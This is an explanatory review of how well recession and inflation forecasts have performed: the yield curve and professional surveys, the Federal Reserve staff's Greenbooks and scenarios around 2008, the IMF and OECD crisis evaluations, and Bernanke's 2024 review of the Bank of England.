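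Rudebusch and Williams called it a puzzle that a model using the yield spread predicted recessions better than professional forecasters, because the spread is freely available and familiar. Economists had been publishing evidence of its value since the 1980s, yet the model's advantage persisted in the later part of the sample. Rudebusch and Williams concluded that forecasters had given the spread too little weight.

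Forecasters could have had reasons to discount the yield curve. Some argued that its relationship with recessions had weakened, and in 2006 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, suggested that unusually low long-term rates might explain the flat curve without implying a slowdown. The recession that began in December 2007 counted against that argument. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that news about unemployment does most to change forecasters' short-term GDP forecasts, while news about the three-month Treasury rate matters more for their forecasts of inflation and of that rate itself. Jacobs did not test the spread between long- and short-term rates, but forecasters who see interest rates chiefly as information about inflation would probably neglect it when they forecast output.

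Later researchers have confirmed the result. Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, added the 2007–09 recession, changed the start and end dates, estimated the model on a moving window of years and used different measures of actual output, and the findings held in every case. *Forecasting Recessions*, an entry in FORRT's online replication record, lists a second successful replication from 2024, which found that the spread and broader financial conditions both do relatively well at the survey's longer horizons.

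These checks are less independent than they look because they all use nearly the same few US recessions. A different starting date changes the calculation but adds no new downturns. The section on early-warning indicators covers similar models for other countries.

### The recession of 2023 that did not come

The professional forecasters and the yield curve next pointed to a recession that did not come. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates very quickly in 2022 to bring down inflation, and the yield curve inverted that autumn and stayed inverted for about two years. Yardeni QuickTakes, an investment newsletter that expected only a slowdown, wrote that a recession in 2023 would be "the most widely anticipated downturn on record". The anxious index was 47.2% in the late 2022 survey, higher than in February 2008, when the Great Recession had already begun.

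Other surveys gave higher odds because they asked about a longer period. Economists' average odds of a recession reached 65% during the rate increases, according to a Bankrate survey reprinted in My Valley Jobs Today's *From AI bubble fears to the job market's 'Great Freeze'*. Output grew in the first quarter of 2023 and kept growing. By August 2024 the professional panel expected growth of 2.6% for that year, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Upward Revisions to Current Year Growth Expectations, but Downward Revisions to Employment* (2024).

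A 47% forecast can be reasonable even if the event does not happen. It adds 0.22 to the sum of squared errors, compared with 0.02 for a 14% forecast. The 65% forecast is harder to defend, although one miss cannot show poor calibration. The yield curve's failure matters more because its reputation rested on having given no false alarms.

Economists have proposed several explanations. One is that the inversion didn't necessarily imply a recession. Long rates reflect the short rates that investors expect in future, and in 2022 and 2023 investors could expect short rates to fall simply because inflation would come down. Economists also point to reasons the rate increases did less damage than usual. Many households had savings left from the pandemic and fixed-rate mortgages that protected them from higher rates. Supply chains and the labor force were also recovering, which allowed inflation to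 fall without large job losses.

These explanations are all plausible, but economists put them together after the event. In 2006 Bernanke also argued that a usual warning sign should not count this time, and a deep recession followed. A forecaster in late 2022 had no reliable way to tell whether the warning would prove right. Forecasters who had followed the advice to give the spread more weight in 2022 would have done worse. This reduces the advantage that Rudebusch and Williams measured, but it doesn't refute their claim, which was about average accuracy over decades.

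The yield curve and professional forecasters may also have been wrong about somewhat different dates. The curve's signal leads by about a year and was strongest in the middle of 2023, so it pointed to a recession in 2024. The economist Menzie Chinn was still writing about "the missing 2024 recession" on the blog Econbrowser in October 2026.

### Tariffs, war and the latest odds

The next scare came in 2025, when the US government imposed large tariffs. In August the panel put the chance of falling output in the fourth quarter at 29.6%. It cut the figure to 22.9% in November, according to a Philadelphia Fed release. Business economists also became more optimistic, raising their median forecast for 2026 growth from 1.3% in June to 2% in November, although they still called tariffs the greatest risk, according to CP24's *Economists see slightly faster US growth, sticky inflation in 2026* (2025).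 Output had grown at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter, a two-year high, according to The Capital Spectator's *US Growth Expected To Moderate In Next Week’s Q4 GDP Report*.

The table gives the panel's odds since then. The figures come from the Philadelphia Fed's releases, except those for two surveys, which come from summaries on a financial blog, EconomicGreenfield's *Philadelphia Fed* (2025) and EconomicGreenfield's *Philadelphia Fed* (2026).

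| Survey | Current quarter | Next quarter (anxious index) | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 22.9% | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| March 2026 | 17.8% | 20.9% | 23.6% |
| May 2026 | 17.9% | 25.1% | 23.0% |
| August 2026 | 13.3% | 20.0% | 20.8% |

In May, during the Iran war, the panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) raised its forecast of consumer price inflation for the current quarter from 2.7% to 6.0%. It raised the probability of falling output in the third quarter by only about three points, from 21.9% to 25.1%. By August that probability was down to 13.3%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). Output grew 4.2% in the third quarter, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), so the forecasters who barely reacted to the war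 were right, at least about output.

The column for four quarters ahead stays between 20.8% and 23.6% through a tariff dispute and a war. The figures from 1989, a year before a recession, were only a little higher, at 28% and 31%. Forecasts look like this when forecasters know little about the period and fall back on a standard answer. That is sensible, but their standard answer is too high, because output has fallen in only about 14% of quarters since the late 1960s.

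The odds of a recession cannot be calculated from the five quarterly probabilities, though readers often try. In the August 2026 survey, the highest of the five is 22.0%. The chance of at least one falling quarter would be 22% if the falls were certain to come together, and about 66% if the quarters were independent. Falling quarters tend to cluster, so the true figure lies between the two, but the survey results don't show exactly where. The Bankrate panel, asked directly at the end of 2025, gave a 28% chance of a recession by the end of 2026, down from 39% three months earlier. In February 2026, members of the National Association for Business Economics were instead asked when the next recession would start. Of those members, 3% thought the country was already in a recession, 17% expected one to start during 2026, and 45% chose the second half of 2027 or later (NABE, 2026).

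*November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) reports that forecasters in the latest survey expect continued growth, with a low probability of a negative quarter. In the latest survey of macroeconomists by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School, the most common answer for when the next recession will start was 2029 or later, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Respondents thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. The start of 2029 is more than two years away, and professional forecasters' record gives no reason to trust their timing beyond the next quarter or two.

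## The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts

The Federal Reserve Board's staff economists in Washington should be among the first to see a US recession coming. Many specialize in one narrow part of the economy, and together they produce a full forecast about every six weeks. If more staff and better data lead to earlier warnings, that should be visible in the Board's forecasting record.

Outsiders can check that record only when the Fed opens its archive, about five years later. The latest year's additions came to about 2,700 pages of staff projections and analysis (Federal Open Market Committee, *Report of the Chief FOIA Officer*, 2026). *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020* (Herbst, Konzem and Scofield, 2026) uses every year that was open in April 2026, the last of which was 2020. The forecasts from 2021 on are still closed, including those made before the inflation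 surge of 2021 to 2023. If the usual delay holds, the 2021 documents will come out in early 2027. Until then, outsiders have only the short description of the staff's outlook in the minutes, which the Fed publishes three weeks after each meeting.

### The staff against private forecasters

Christina and David Romer started the debate in 2000 with a study of forecasts up to 1991. They found that the staff's forecasts of inflation and output were unbiased and much better than commercial ones. Someone who already had the staff forecast would have gained little from adding a private one. Romer and Romer credited the size and specialization of the staff. Their main test was a regression:

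outcome = α + β₁ × private forecast + β₂ × staff forecast + error

If β₂ is clearly different from zero, the staff forecast contains information that the private forecast lacks.

D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, repeated the test with data up to 2001, the last year for which the staff forecasts were then public. They also compared the staff and the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a naive forecast, the average growth rate so far, which Celasun and colleagues also used to test the IMF's forecasts. The table shows each forecaster's average squared error divided by the naive forecast's, so a figure above 1 again means the naive forecast was better.

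| Horizon | Staff, 1974–91 | Private, 1974–91 | Staff, 1992–2001 | Private, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 1 quarter | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 quarters | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 3 quarters | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| 4 quarters | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.29 | 1.06 |

In the later period, the staff's year-ahead growth forecasts were 29% worse than the naive forecast and worse than private forecasts. Even in the earlier period, the staff did not beat private forecasters on growth at every horizon. Its clear lead then was in inflation, where its year-ahead error ratio was 0.38, against 0.62 for the private panel. After 1991, the staff kept a reliable advantage only at very short horizons.

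D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that the economy became calmer but harder to predict, because one quarter's growth became less useful for forecasting the next. They also suspect that part of the staff's earlier lead came from knowing where interest rates were headed, an advantage that shrank as the Fed became more open about its plans.

The staff's lead may also have shrunk partly because recessions became less frequent. The years from 1974 to 1991 include four recessions and the following decade only one. According to *The Superiority of Greenbook Forecasts and the Role of Recessions*, the staff's lead in forecasting real activity before 1992 came entirely from recessions, and private forecasters sometimes do better when recessions are excluded. This does not show that the staff saw recessions coming, because it would have had the same lead if it had only recognized them quickly once they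 had begun.

Ekşi, Orman and Taş (2017), in *Has the forecasting performance of the Federal Reserve's Greenbooks changed over time?*, reached a more favorable conclusion. Using data from 1974 to 2009, they found that the staff outperformed commercial forecasters at every horizon throughout the period, although the gap narrowed at longer horizons after the early to mid-1980s. They let the regression weights drift over time. D'Agostino and Whelan estimated the weights separately for each period, so one unusual decade affected their results more. The longer sample also includes most of the 2007–09 recession, which would help the staff if it does best in recessions.

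The disagreement matters less for early warning than it seems, because even if the staff outperformed private forecasters a year ahead, neither predicted output growth well at that horizon. Ekşi and colleagues report that the staff and private forecasts together explained 48% of the variation in growth in the current quarter but only 14% a year ahead.

*The Accuracy of Forecasts Prepared for the Federal Open Market Committee* (Chang and Hanson, 2015) compares staff forecasts from 1997 to 2008 with three simple statistical methods. The staff was significantly more accurate at horizons of less than a quarter. At one year, at least one of the simple methods was usually as accurate. That comparison is slightly unfair to the staff, because nobody knew in advance which of the three methods would do best.

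The newest comparison covers only inflation. In a 2026 Dallas Fed article, *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, Chudik and Martínez García matched 318 staff forecasts from 1980 to 2019 with forecasts from the Blue Chip survey of private economists. The average squared error for inflation over the next four quarters was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for Blue Chip. Averaging the two forecasts reduced the error slightly, to 1.54. The staff forecasts were more accurate early in the sample, and the Blue Chip forecasts were generally more accurate from the early 2000s.

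The staff changed its forecasts more boldly than private economists did, but this did not make them more accurate. During the deflation scare of the early 2000s, the staff departed noticeably from the private consensus and was wrong. It was also worse at anticipating sharp rises in inflation. In the worst 5% of underestimates, inflation exceeded the staff's forecast by at least 2.17 percentage points, against 1.60 for Blue Chip.

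According to most of these studies, the staff is good at assessing the current quarter. That is useful in a recession because the official announcement comes late. The evidence that the staff sees further ahead than other forecasters is much weaker.

### From the housing slump to the 2008 recession

In the December 2006 Greenbook, the Federal Reserve staff's baseline forecast was output growth of about 2% in the first half of 2007, 2.4% in the second half and 2.5% in 2008. The staff also considered seven alternative scenarios, including an extended housing decline, with 2.3% growth in 2008, and tighter financial conditions, with 1.9%. Both problems occurred, but no scenario in the document had growth in 2008 below 1.9%. In current data, output fell about 2.5% over the four quarters of that year.

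By the middle of 2007 the staff had most of the relevant facts about housing. The charts for the June meeting, in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee*, include a staff model's estimate that single-family houses were overvalued by about 27% at their peak in 2006. Another chart compares the fall in housing starts with the major declines of 1972–75, 1977–81 and 1990–91, all of which overlapped with recessions. The staff still expected starts to bottom out at the end of 2007 and then recover, and it slightly raised its growth forecast for 2008.

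| Staff forecast | Growth over 2008 | Unemployment at end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| June 2007 | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2007 | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| January 9, 2008 | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| Outcome | about −2.5% | 6.7% by the December meeting |

The outcome for unemployment is the figure in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Minutes* for December 2008.

The Federal Reserve staff cut its growth forecast for 2008 by nearly half a percentage point between October and December 2007. The recession began in December, but according to the transcript of that month's meeting, the staff's research director, David Stockton, said that in the staff's forecast "the economy avoids recession".

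Stockton told the committee that its members might see the staff forecast as the average of two worse outcomes, one in which growth and inflation picked up and one in which the economy fell into recession. He also recalled that in the autumn of 2000 the staff had forecast "muddling through" just before a mild recession. But in 2000 manufacturers had been giving the Fed grim reports about their orders. This time the reports from businesses were mixed and did not conflict with the official data, so he kept the forecast.

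In its update of January 9, 2008, the Federal Reserve staff raised its estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2007, when the economy peaked, from 0.1% to 1.3% because consumers had spent more than expected. The staff had expected private employers to add 50,000 jobs in December, but they cut 13,000. Even so, the staff lowered its growth forecast for 2008 by only 0.3 percentage points and made no further allowance for the effects of the financial turmoil.

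In the January forecast, the staff assumed that the Fed would hold its interest rate at 4.25% until the middle of 2009. The Fed cut the rate almost to zero by December 2008. Lower interest rates should have raised growth above the forecast, so the policy assumption does not explain why the forecast was too high.

The staff recognized the recession in March 2008. Washington Monthly's *Fed Watch* (2008) quotes the minutes, in which the staff projected that output would contract in the first half of the year and rise slowly in the second. The New York Fed's *Blackbook* (2008), a separate briefing by that bank's economists, gives essentially the same forecast for the first half, a fall in output at an annual rate of 0.7%. The New York Fed's economists believed the country was already in recession.

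Under a strict rule, the staff missed the recession a year ahead and again in the month it began, but caught it three months later, almost nine months before the official announcement. In February, the professional panel described in the previous section was still forecasting weak growth for both quarters. But the New York Fed put the chance of two consecutive quarters of falling output in 2008 at about 70%, and the Wall Street dealers it surveyed gave almost the same odds of a recession. The Fed's extra information therefore put it ahead of outside forecasters by a few weeks at most.

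The Fed's economists recognized the recession but not how bad it would be. The New York Fed expected a strong rebound in the second half of 2008, and the Board staff expected a weak one. The New York economists also gave a "credit crunch" scenario a probability of just under 50%, but they scaled it so that a typical recession in that scenario would be only as deep as the mild one of 1990–91.

The policymakers who read these forecasts also make their own, and in the middle of the recession they became more optimistic. The Washington Times (2008) reported in May that they expected growth between 0.3% and 1.2% that year. In June they raised the range to between 1.0% and 1.6%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections*. In October, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed, they cut it to between 0% and 0.3%. They also cut their range for 2009 from between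 2.0% and 2.8% to between −0.2% and 1.1%.

In December 2008, a year into the recession, the staff correctly projected that output would fall in 2009 as a whole, but they substantially underestimated the severity of the downturn. They expected growth slightly above the economy's long-run rate in 2010, according to the minutes reprinted in Mosler Economics' *Fed Minutes* (2009). They also expected unemployment to peak at 8.2% at the end of 2009, as Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic* notes, but it reached 10% in October of that year.

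### The record of alternative scenarios

In the first two decades of this century, the staff typically gave the committee six or seven alternative scenarios along with the baseline forecast. If the staff saw trouble coming but judged it less likely than slow growth, its concern should appear in those scenarios.

Herbst and colleagues collected 1,265 scenarios that the staff presented between 1968 and 2020. The first two, in April 1968, described what might happen to the international monetary system after the collapse of an arrangement that had held down the price of gold. Scenarios became common after 1996, when the staff began using a new model of the US economy. Each scenario usually comes from a single model and takes much less work than the baseline, which a large team prepares with several models and a good deal of judgment.

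Since 2000, 88% of the documents have contained scenarios covering at least three of the four possible combinations of growth above or below the baseline and inflation above or below it. In December 2006, however, the scenarios spanned a narrow range of values.

To test the scenarios, Herbst and colleagues measured how far each one, and the baseline, was from what happened over the following year:

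distance ∝ √[(growth forecast − actual growth)² + (inflation forecast − actual inflation)²]

Inflation here means core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. The errors in growth and inflation have equal weight, but growth usually varies much more, so it largely determines which path is closest. Herbst and colleagues used the latest revised data, which the staff did not have, and they describe the measure as a rough guide.

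The baseline was closest to the outcome in only 16% of cases, compared with 14% for a path picked at random from about seven. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the scenarios were plausible paths for the economy, and note that many of the closest ones match how economists now explain the period.

| Meeting | Closest scenario | Distance from outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 2000 | 11,000 Wilshire (a fall in share prices) | 0.70 |
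| June 2006 | Housing Slump | 0.08 |
| March 2007 | Business Pessimism | 0.04 |
| December 2008 | Bigger Fiscal Package | 0.32 |
| September 2009 | Labor Market Damage | 0.26 |
| March 2018 | Recession | 0.17 |
| October 2019 | Recession | 0.15 |
| April 2020 | Early Moderation | 0.94 |

These are the best matches of their years, and typical matches were worse. At some meetings during the financial crisis and the pandemic, even the closest scenario was more than 2.5 away. Errors were small from 2012 to 2017, when little went wrong, and the baseline was often the closest path.

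### Why the closest scenario is weak evidence

Each entry in the table is the path that came closest to the outcome, chosen from seven paths at each of the year's eight meetings. That makes it the best of more than 50 forecasts, and some of them would have come close even if the staff had drawn the numbers at random from a sensible range.

The 16% figure is also hard to interpret. Suppose the baseline is 2% growth, six scenarios give −1%, 0%, 1%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and outcomes scatter evenly around 2% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The baseline has the lowest average squared error of the seven forecasts, but it is closest only 16% of the time, because the 1% or 3% scenario is closer whenever the outcome is more than half a point from the baseline. The two extreme scenarios are each closest just as often. A low score for the baseline therefore shows neither that it was poor nor that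 the scenarios contained information. With around 160 meetings, the difference between 16% and 14% is also well within the margin of error.

The winning scenarios do not show that the staff foresaw a deep recession, though their names may suggest otherwise. "Housing Slump" correctly projected slow growth, but the period over which it matched growth and inflation ended no later than the third quarter of 2007, before the recession began. "Business Pessimism" was compared with a period that ended no later than the second quarter of 2008, before the collapse of that autumn.

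The two scenarios called "Recession" are even less impressive. The one from March 2018 was closest to the outcome in a year without a recession. The one from September 2018 had the same growth as the baseline until 2021, so a one-year test could not tell them apart. The October 2019 scenario was close because the pandemic reduced output over the following year. Nobody writing it could have had a virus in mind, so the match is a coincidence.

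The pattern across categories is stronger evidence than one well-named scenario because it is harder to attribute to luck. Between 2006 and 2009, scenarios about financial markets consistently came closer to the outcome than the baseline did, which suggests that the staff was worrying about the right part of the economy. But the baseline was much too optimistic in those years, so almost any scenario with lower growth would have been more accurate, whatever its subject.

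In 2008 the staff also began to state whether it saw the risks to its forecast as balanced. From then until mid-2017, it usually judged that growth was more likely to be weaker than forecast. The economy was in recession at the start of this period and then grew for eight years. A warning repeated for that long is almost no help in predicting when the next recession will begin. The staff did not write more pessimistic scenarios in response to this judgment.

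Scenarios can be useful without being forecasts. In December 2024, when reporters asked about tariffs, the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, referred to scenarios the staff had prepared years earlier. The September 2018 document contains one called "Higher trade barriers", in which output falls slightly during 2019. Policymakers who have already seen how a shock might spread and debated the response can act sooner when it comes. Powell called the scenarios "one of the best things" the staff does. Herbst and colleagues leave to future research whether the scenarios have changed the committee's decisions.

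A fairer test of scenarios as warnings would need probabilities set in advance. The New York Fed's economists attached them in 2008. Between December 2007 and March 2008, they went from seeing a 5% chance that growth would fall below −2% to seeing the same chance that it would fall below −4%. Anyone can score forecasts like these in the same way as recession probabilities. The Board staff's scenarios had no probabilities, so a committee member reading about tighter financial conditions in December 2006 could not tell whether the staff thought that scenario had a 5% or a 40% chance.

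## Official inquiries into missed crises and inflation

The Federal Reserve's archive shows what its staff wrote, but not what they left out or why colleagues ignored a warning. Official inquiries can reveal more because investigators can read confidential documents and interview the people involved. Several institutions examined their own forecasts after the financial crisis of 2007–09 and again after the inflation surge of 2021–23.

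### What the IMF said before the financial crisis

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examines the Fund's surveillance (its monitoring of the world economy and of each member country) from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators accepted that the IMF had not predicted the crisis, and judged it on the more lenient test of whether it had identified the weaknesses that made a crisis possible and told its members about them.

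The IMF mostly did not anticipate the global financial crisis. In the April 2007 World Economic Outlook, it forecast continued strong growth and judged that global risks had declined since the previous September. Its separate report on financial markets mentioned many of the relevant dangers, including the spread of complex investments bought with borrowed money, but only in general terms and alongside assurances that large banks were sound. Almost half of the IMF economists surveyed in the departments that monitor individual countries seldom or never used that report.

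In a confidential session in July 2007, IMF staff told the Executive Board, which represents member governments, that they had raised their growth forecast, so the IMF was not hiding a gloomier view.

The evaluators also compared what the IMF told individual countries.

IMF staff first analyzed subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, in their July 2007 report on the United States, more than six months after problems had surfaced. Staff still thought a "soft landing" was most likely. The US authorities had refused the IMF's repeated requests to examine the country's whole financial system.

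The IMF examined Britain's financial system in February 2006. Its staff noted that banks were borrowing more from financial markets and that subprime lending was growing, but concluded that the banking system was among the strongest in the advanced economies. Two years later the government nationalized the lender Northern Rock.

Iceland's banking sector grew from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%, but in 2007 IMF staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable" and worried mainly about overheating. A Board member objected that Iceland was operating like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. The IMF then left the country without a mission chief for about six months. In August 2008, shortly before the banks collapsed, one IMF team reported that stress tests showed a resilient banking system, while another warned of possible "severe financial strain".

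In early 2007 an internal task force had chosen the IMF's work on both Iceland and the United States as examples of good practice.

### Why the warnings had no effect

The best-known warning came from the IMF's own chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, who told a Federal Reserve conference in August 2005 that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and cause a full-blown liquidity crisis. The IMF put the speech on its website but did not change its work program or main publications in response. Most people who discussed this with the evaluators said staff had thought such a crisis improbable. Some said other officials had resented Rajan's taking the lead on financial matters.

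The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office put much of the blame on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question its shared assumptions. Most IMF staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline banks and that advanced economies were unlikely to have financial crises. Departments shared little information, and comments from other departments usually arrived too late to change a report.

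Staff also had personal reasons to agree with the prevailing view. Several senior staff felt that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", while nobody was punished for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. Economists working on large countries expected management to side with the government in a dispute. One described the final meetings with officials as "just negotiation sessions on language". Staff reported no overt pressure from the United States, so in that case they seem to have censored themselves.

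In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, even though its staff had no better access to data than before, so a shortage of data was not the main problem.

Unlike many inquiries, the evaluation could assess warnings that the IMF had given to some countries. In 2001 the IMF started a regular exercise to identify emerging economies at risk of crisis. Using data from September 2007, this exercise gave a medium or high risk rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF program. However, the evaluation did not report a false alarm rate, and a broad "medium" category makes it easier to catch every case.

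Separate departments and career worries existed throughout the IMF, so they cannot by themselves explain why it warned several emerging economies but not the United States or Britain. Deference to powerful members fits those two cases but not Iceland, which had little influence over the Fund. The belief that advanced economies were safe fits all three. Switzerland is a partial exception. IMF staff who examined its financial system in May 2007 raised concerns about the high leverage of its two largest banks, but the main report on the country that year played them down.

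Some senior staff and Board members suggested including advanced economies in the risk exercise as early as 2003–04, but the IMF added them only in 2009. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, staff then tested the new method on data available in 2006, and it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks for 2007. The test is weak evidence of what the exercise could have achieved, because the people who designed the method already knew which countries had suffered crises.

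The same problem affects the evaluation as a whole. Its stated aim was "learning, rather than accountability", and the evaluators openly used hindsight. After 2008 it was easy to pick out Rajan's speech and the remark about Iceland, but it is harder to know how many equally confident warnings proved wrong. The IMF's own main warning in those years was that large trade imbalances could end in a disorderly fall in the dollar, but during the crisis investors bought dollars for safety. A bolder IMF might therefore have emphasized the wrong danger more strongly.

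The evaluators advised the IMF to reward candor, consider dissenting views and connect its work on banks with its work on the wider economy. They listed reviews from the previous 15 years that had reached similar conclusions, so the IMF had already received some of this advice but had not fixed the problems.

### The OECD's repeated optimism

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reviewed its own forecasts in 2014. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that from 2007 to 2012 the OECD's May forecasts of the following year's growth were 1.4 percentage points too high on average. Lewis and Pain (2014) explain in *Lessons from OECD forecasts during and after the financial crisis* that the OECD underestimated the slowdown and then overestimated the recovery. Many other forecasters made similar errors.

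The OECD's forecast errors were larger for countries that traded more with the rest of the world. Recoveries were also weaker than forecast where banks had entered the crisis with little capital to absorb losses, according to findings listed in beSpacific's *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* (2014). Both results suggest the forecasters underestimated the spread of trouble through trade and banking.

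OECD staff also repeatedly assumed that the euro area's debt crisis would stabilize or ease. The working paper *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* found that growth was weaker than expected in European countries where bond spreads, the extra interest governments pay compared with the safest borrowers, were higher than the staff had assumed. An assumption like this can turn one missed crisis into several years of overly optimistic forecasts. The main findings do not show whether anyone at the OECD argued against the assumption.

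*External agencies forecast evaluations*, by Britain's budget watchdog, the OBR, reports that the OECD responded to its forecasting failure in the financial crisis by using indices of financial conditions and working to add banks to its models. Those changes addressed that failure, but the next large errors came from a pandemic and an energy shock.

### Inflation forecasts from 2021 to 2023

In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing board asked Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, to review the Bank's forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the Bank with other central banks. The table gives root mean squared errors, which weight large misses heavily, in percentage points. The last row is for the average private forecast of UK inflation, from Consensus Economics.

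| Forecaster | One year ahead, 2015–19 | One year ahead, early 2020 to early 2021 | One year ahead, mid-2021 to autumn 2023 | One quarter ahead, mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 | 1.23 |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 | 1.38 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 | 1.76 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 | 0.70 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 | 1.12 |
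| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 | 1.27 |
| Private forecasters, UK | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 | 1.01 |

The Bank of England's and the ECB's year-ahead forecast errors were about seven times as large from mid-2021 as in 2015–19. Ranking central banks by the size of their errors is weak evidence of skill, because the three with the largest errors, in Sweden, the euro area and Britain, served the economies with the highest peak inflation and so had a larger rise to forecast. The later period also covers only ten quarters and essentially one event.

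Bernanke left the Federal Reserve out of this table because it times its forecasts differently. *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, by the ECB economists Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022), compares forecasts published during 2021 by the ECB, the Bank of England and the Fed's policymakers with inflation in the last quarter of that year. None foresaw the surge, and their errors were broadly similar. The Fed and the ECB had a small advantage because they usually published later and had one more month of data. The Fed staff's forecasts for 2021 are not yet public.

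The Bank of Japan, by contrast, seems to have forecast too much inflation for the year to March 2022. Cuts in mobile phone charges had lowered prices there by about 1.1%.

Bernanke took the similarity of the errors as evidence that global shocks were the main cause, and that any weaknesses in forecasting methods were common to central banks. The similarity shows that the Bank of England's forecasts were not unusually bad, but not whether the errors came from shocks or shared mistakes. The Bank's errors had a 0.97 correlation with those of private forecasters of UK inflation, as one would expect if they all used similar models and the same market prices for energy.

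### How much of the error came from energy

Central banks usually do not forecast oil and gas prices themselves. They take them from futures markets, where traders agree on prices for later delivery, and work out what inflation would be if those prices were right. Economists can then divide an inflation error into two parts:

total error = effect of wrong assumptions + everything else

To estimate how much of a forecast error came from wrong assumptions, economists rerun the forecasting model with the actual values of energy prices and the other assumed variables, and see how much the forecast changes. The estimate is only as accurate as the model's account of how energy prices affect other prices.

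Chahad and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the ECB's inflation forecast errors for 2021 and the first quarter of 2022 to wrong assumptions, mainly about energy. In the first quarter of 2022, inflation was 2.0 percentage points higher than the ECB had forecast three months earlier, the largest miss at that horizon since its first staff forecasts in 1998. Wrong assumptions and related energy errors accounted for 1.6 points of that miss.

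Energy then explained less of the error. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2023) found in *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff* that wrong assumptions explained half of the error for the third quarter of 2022 and almost none of it for the fourth, though by then the total error was back within its usual range.

The third study, *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2024), weakened the first one's conclusion. By 2024 ECB staff had added gas prices to their models separately from oil. The study found that even if staff had known the future paths of oil and gas prices, their models would still have substantially underestimated energy inflation in 2022 and then overestimated it in early 2023. Wrong oil price assumptions typically explained about 90% of the errors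 in energy inflation forecasts before the pandemic, but about 40% from 2020 to 2023.

There appears to have been a regime shift in how energy prices reach consumers. Gas and oil prices had moved closely together for years, so forecasters could use oil as a guide to both. In late 2021 wholesale gas prices were rising at an annual rate of 540%, about four times the previous record. In some countries, electricity suppliers passed higher wholesale prices on to households almost immediately, which had previously taken three to twelve months. No economist could have known in 2020 that Russia would invade Ukraine, but forecasters had chosen to use oil prices to represent all energy prices in their models.

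UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from the middle of 2021. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of that gap to later rises in energy prices and most of the rest to other global factors. Those shocks don't fully explain why inflation then stayed high. After 2022 the Bank's forecasts of inflation and wage growth two or three years ahead were repeatedly too low, possibly because companies and workers had changed how they set prices and wages.

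### What Bernanke found

Bernanke and his team conducted about 60 interviews. He also spent three weeks at the Bank and attended the Monetary Policy Committee's interest-rate meetings. He judged that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable" in those years. His most serious criticism was of the Bank's forecasting systems. Some of the software was out of date, staff had to copy results by hand from one model to another, and the central model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings. Staff were so busy producing the next forecast that they had little time to fix the system or study past errors.

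Staff also started each forecast from the previous one and made small adjustments. That usually works, but it can make forecasters slower to recognize that the economy has changed. When a model gave implausible results, staff and committee members used their judgment to correct them, and these corrections could hide a fault in the model for years.

Another problem was that the Bank sometimes published forecasts its policymakers probably did not believe. By convention, it assumed that interest rates would follow market expectations and that the government would do only what it had already announced. Bernanke gave three examples:

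| Forecast | Assumption | What people expected |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021: high unemployment | The government's pandemic wage support would end | The government would extend it |
| August 2022: high inflation and a long recession | Households would get no help with energy bills | The government would step in |
| November 2022: a long recession | Interest rates would follow the market's high path | The committee probably expected lower rates |

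The recession that the Bank of England forecast in November 2022 didn't happen. A tally of published forecasts would include it as a false alarm, but the forecast didn't clearly show what the committee thought most likely. Publishing such forecasts also makes it harder for the public to recognize a real warning.

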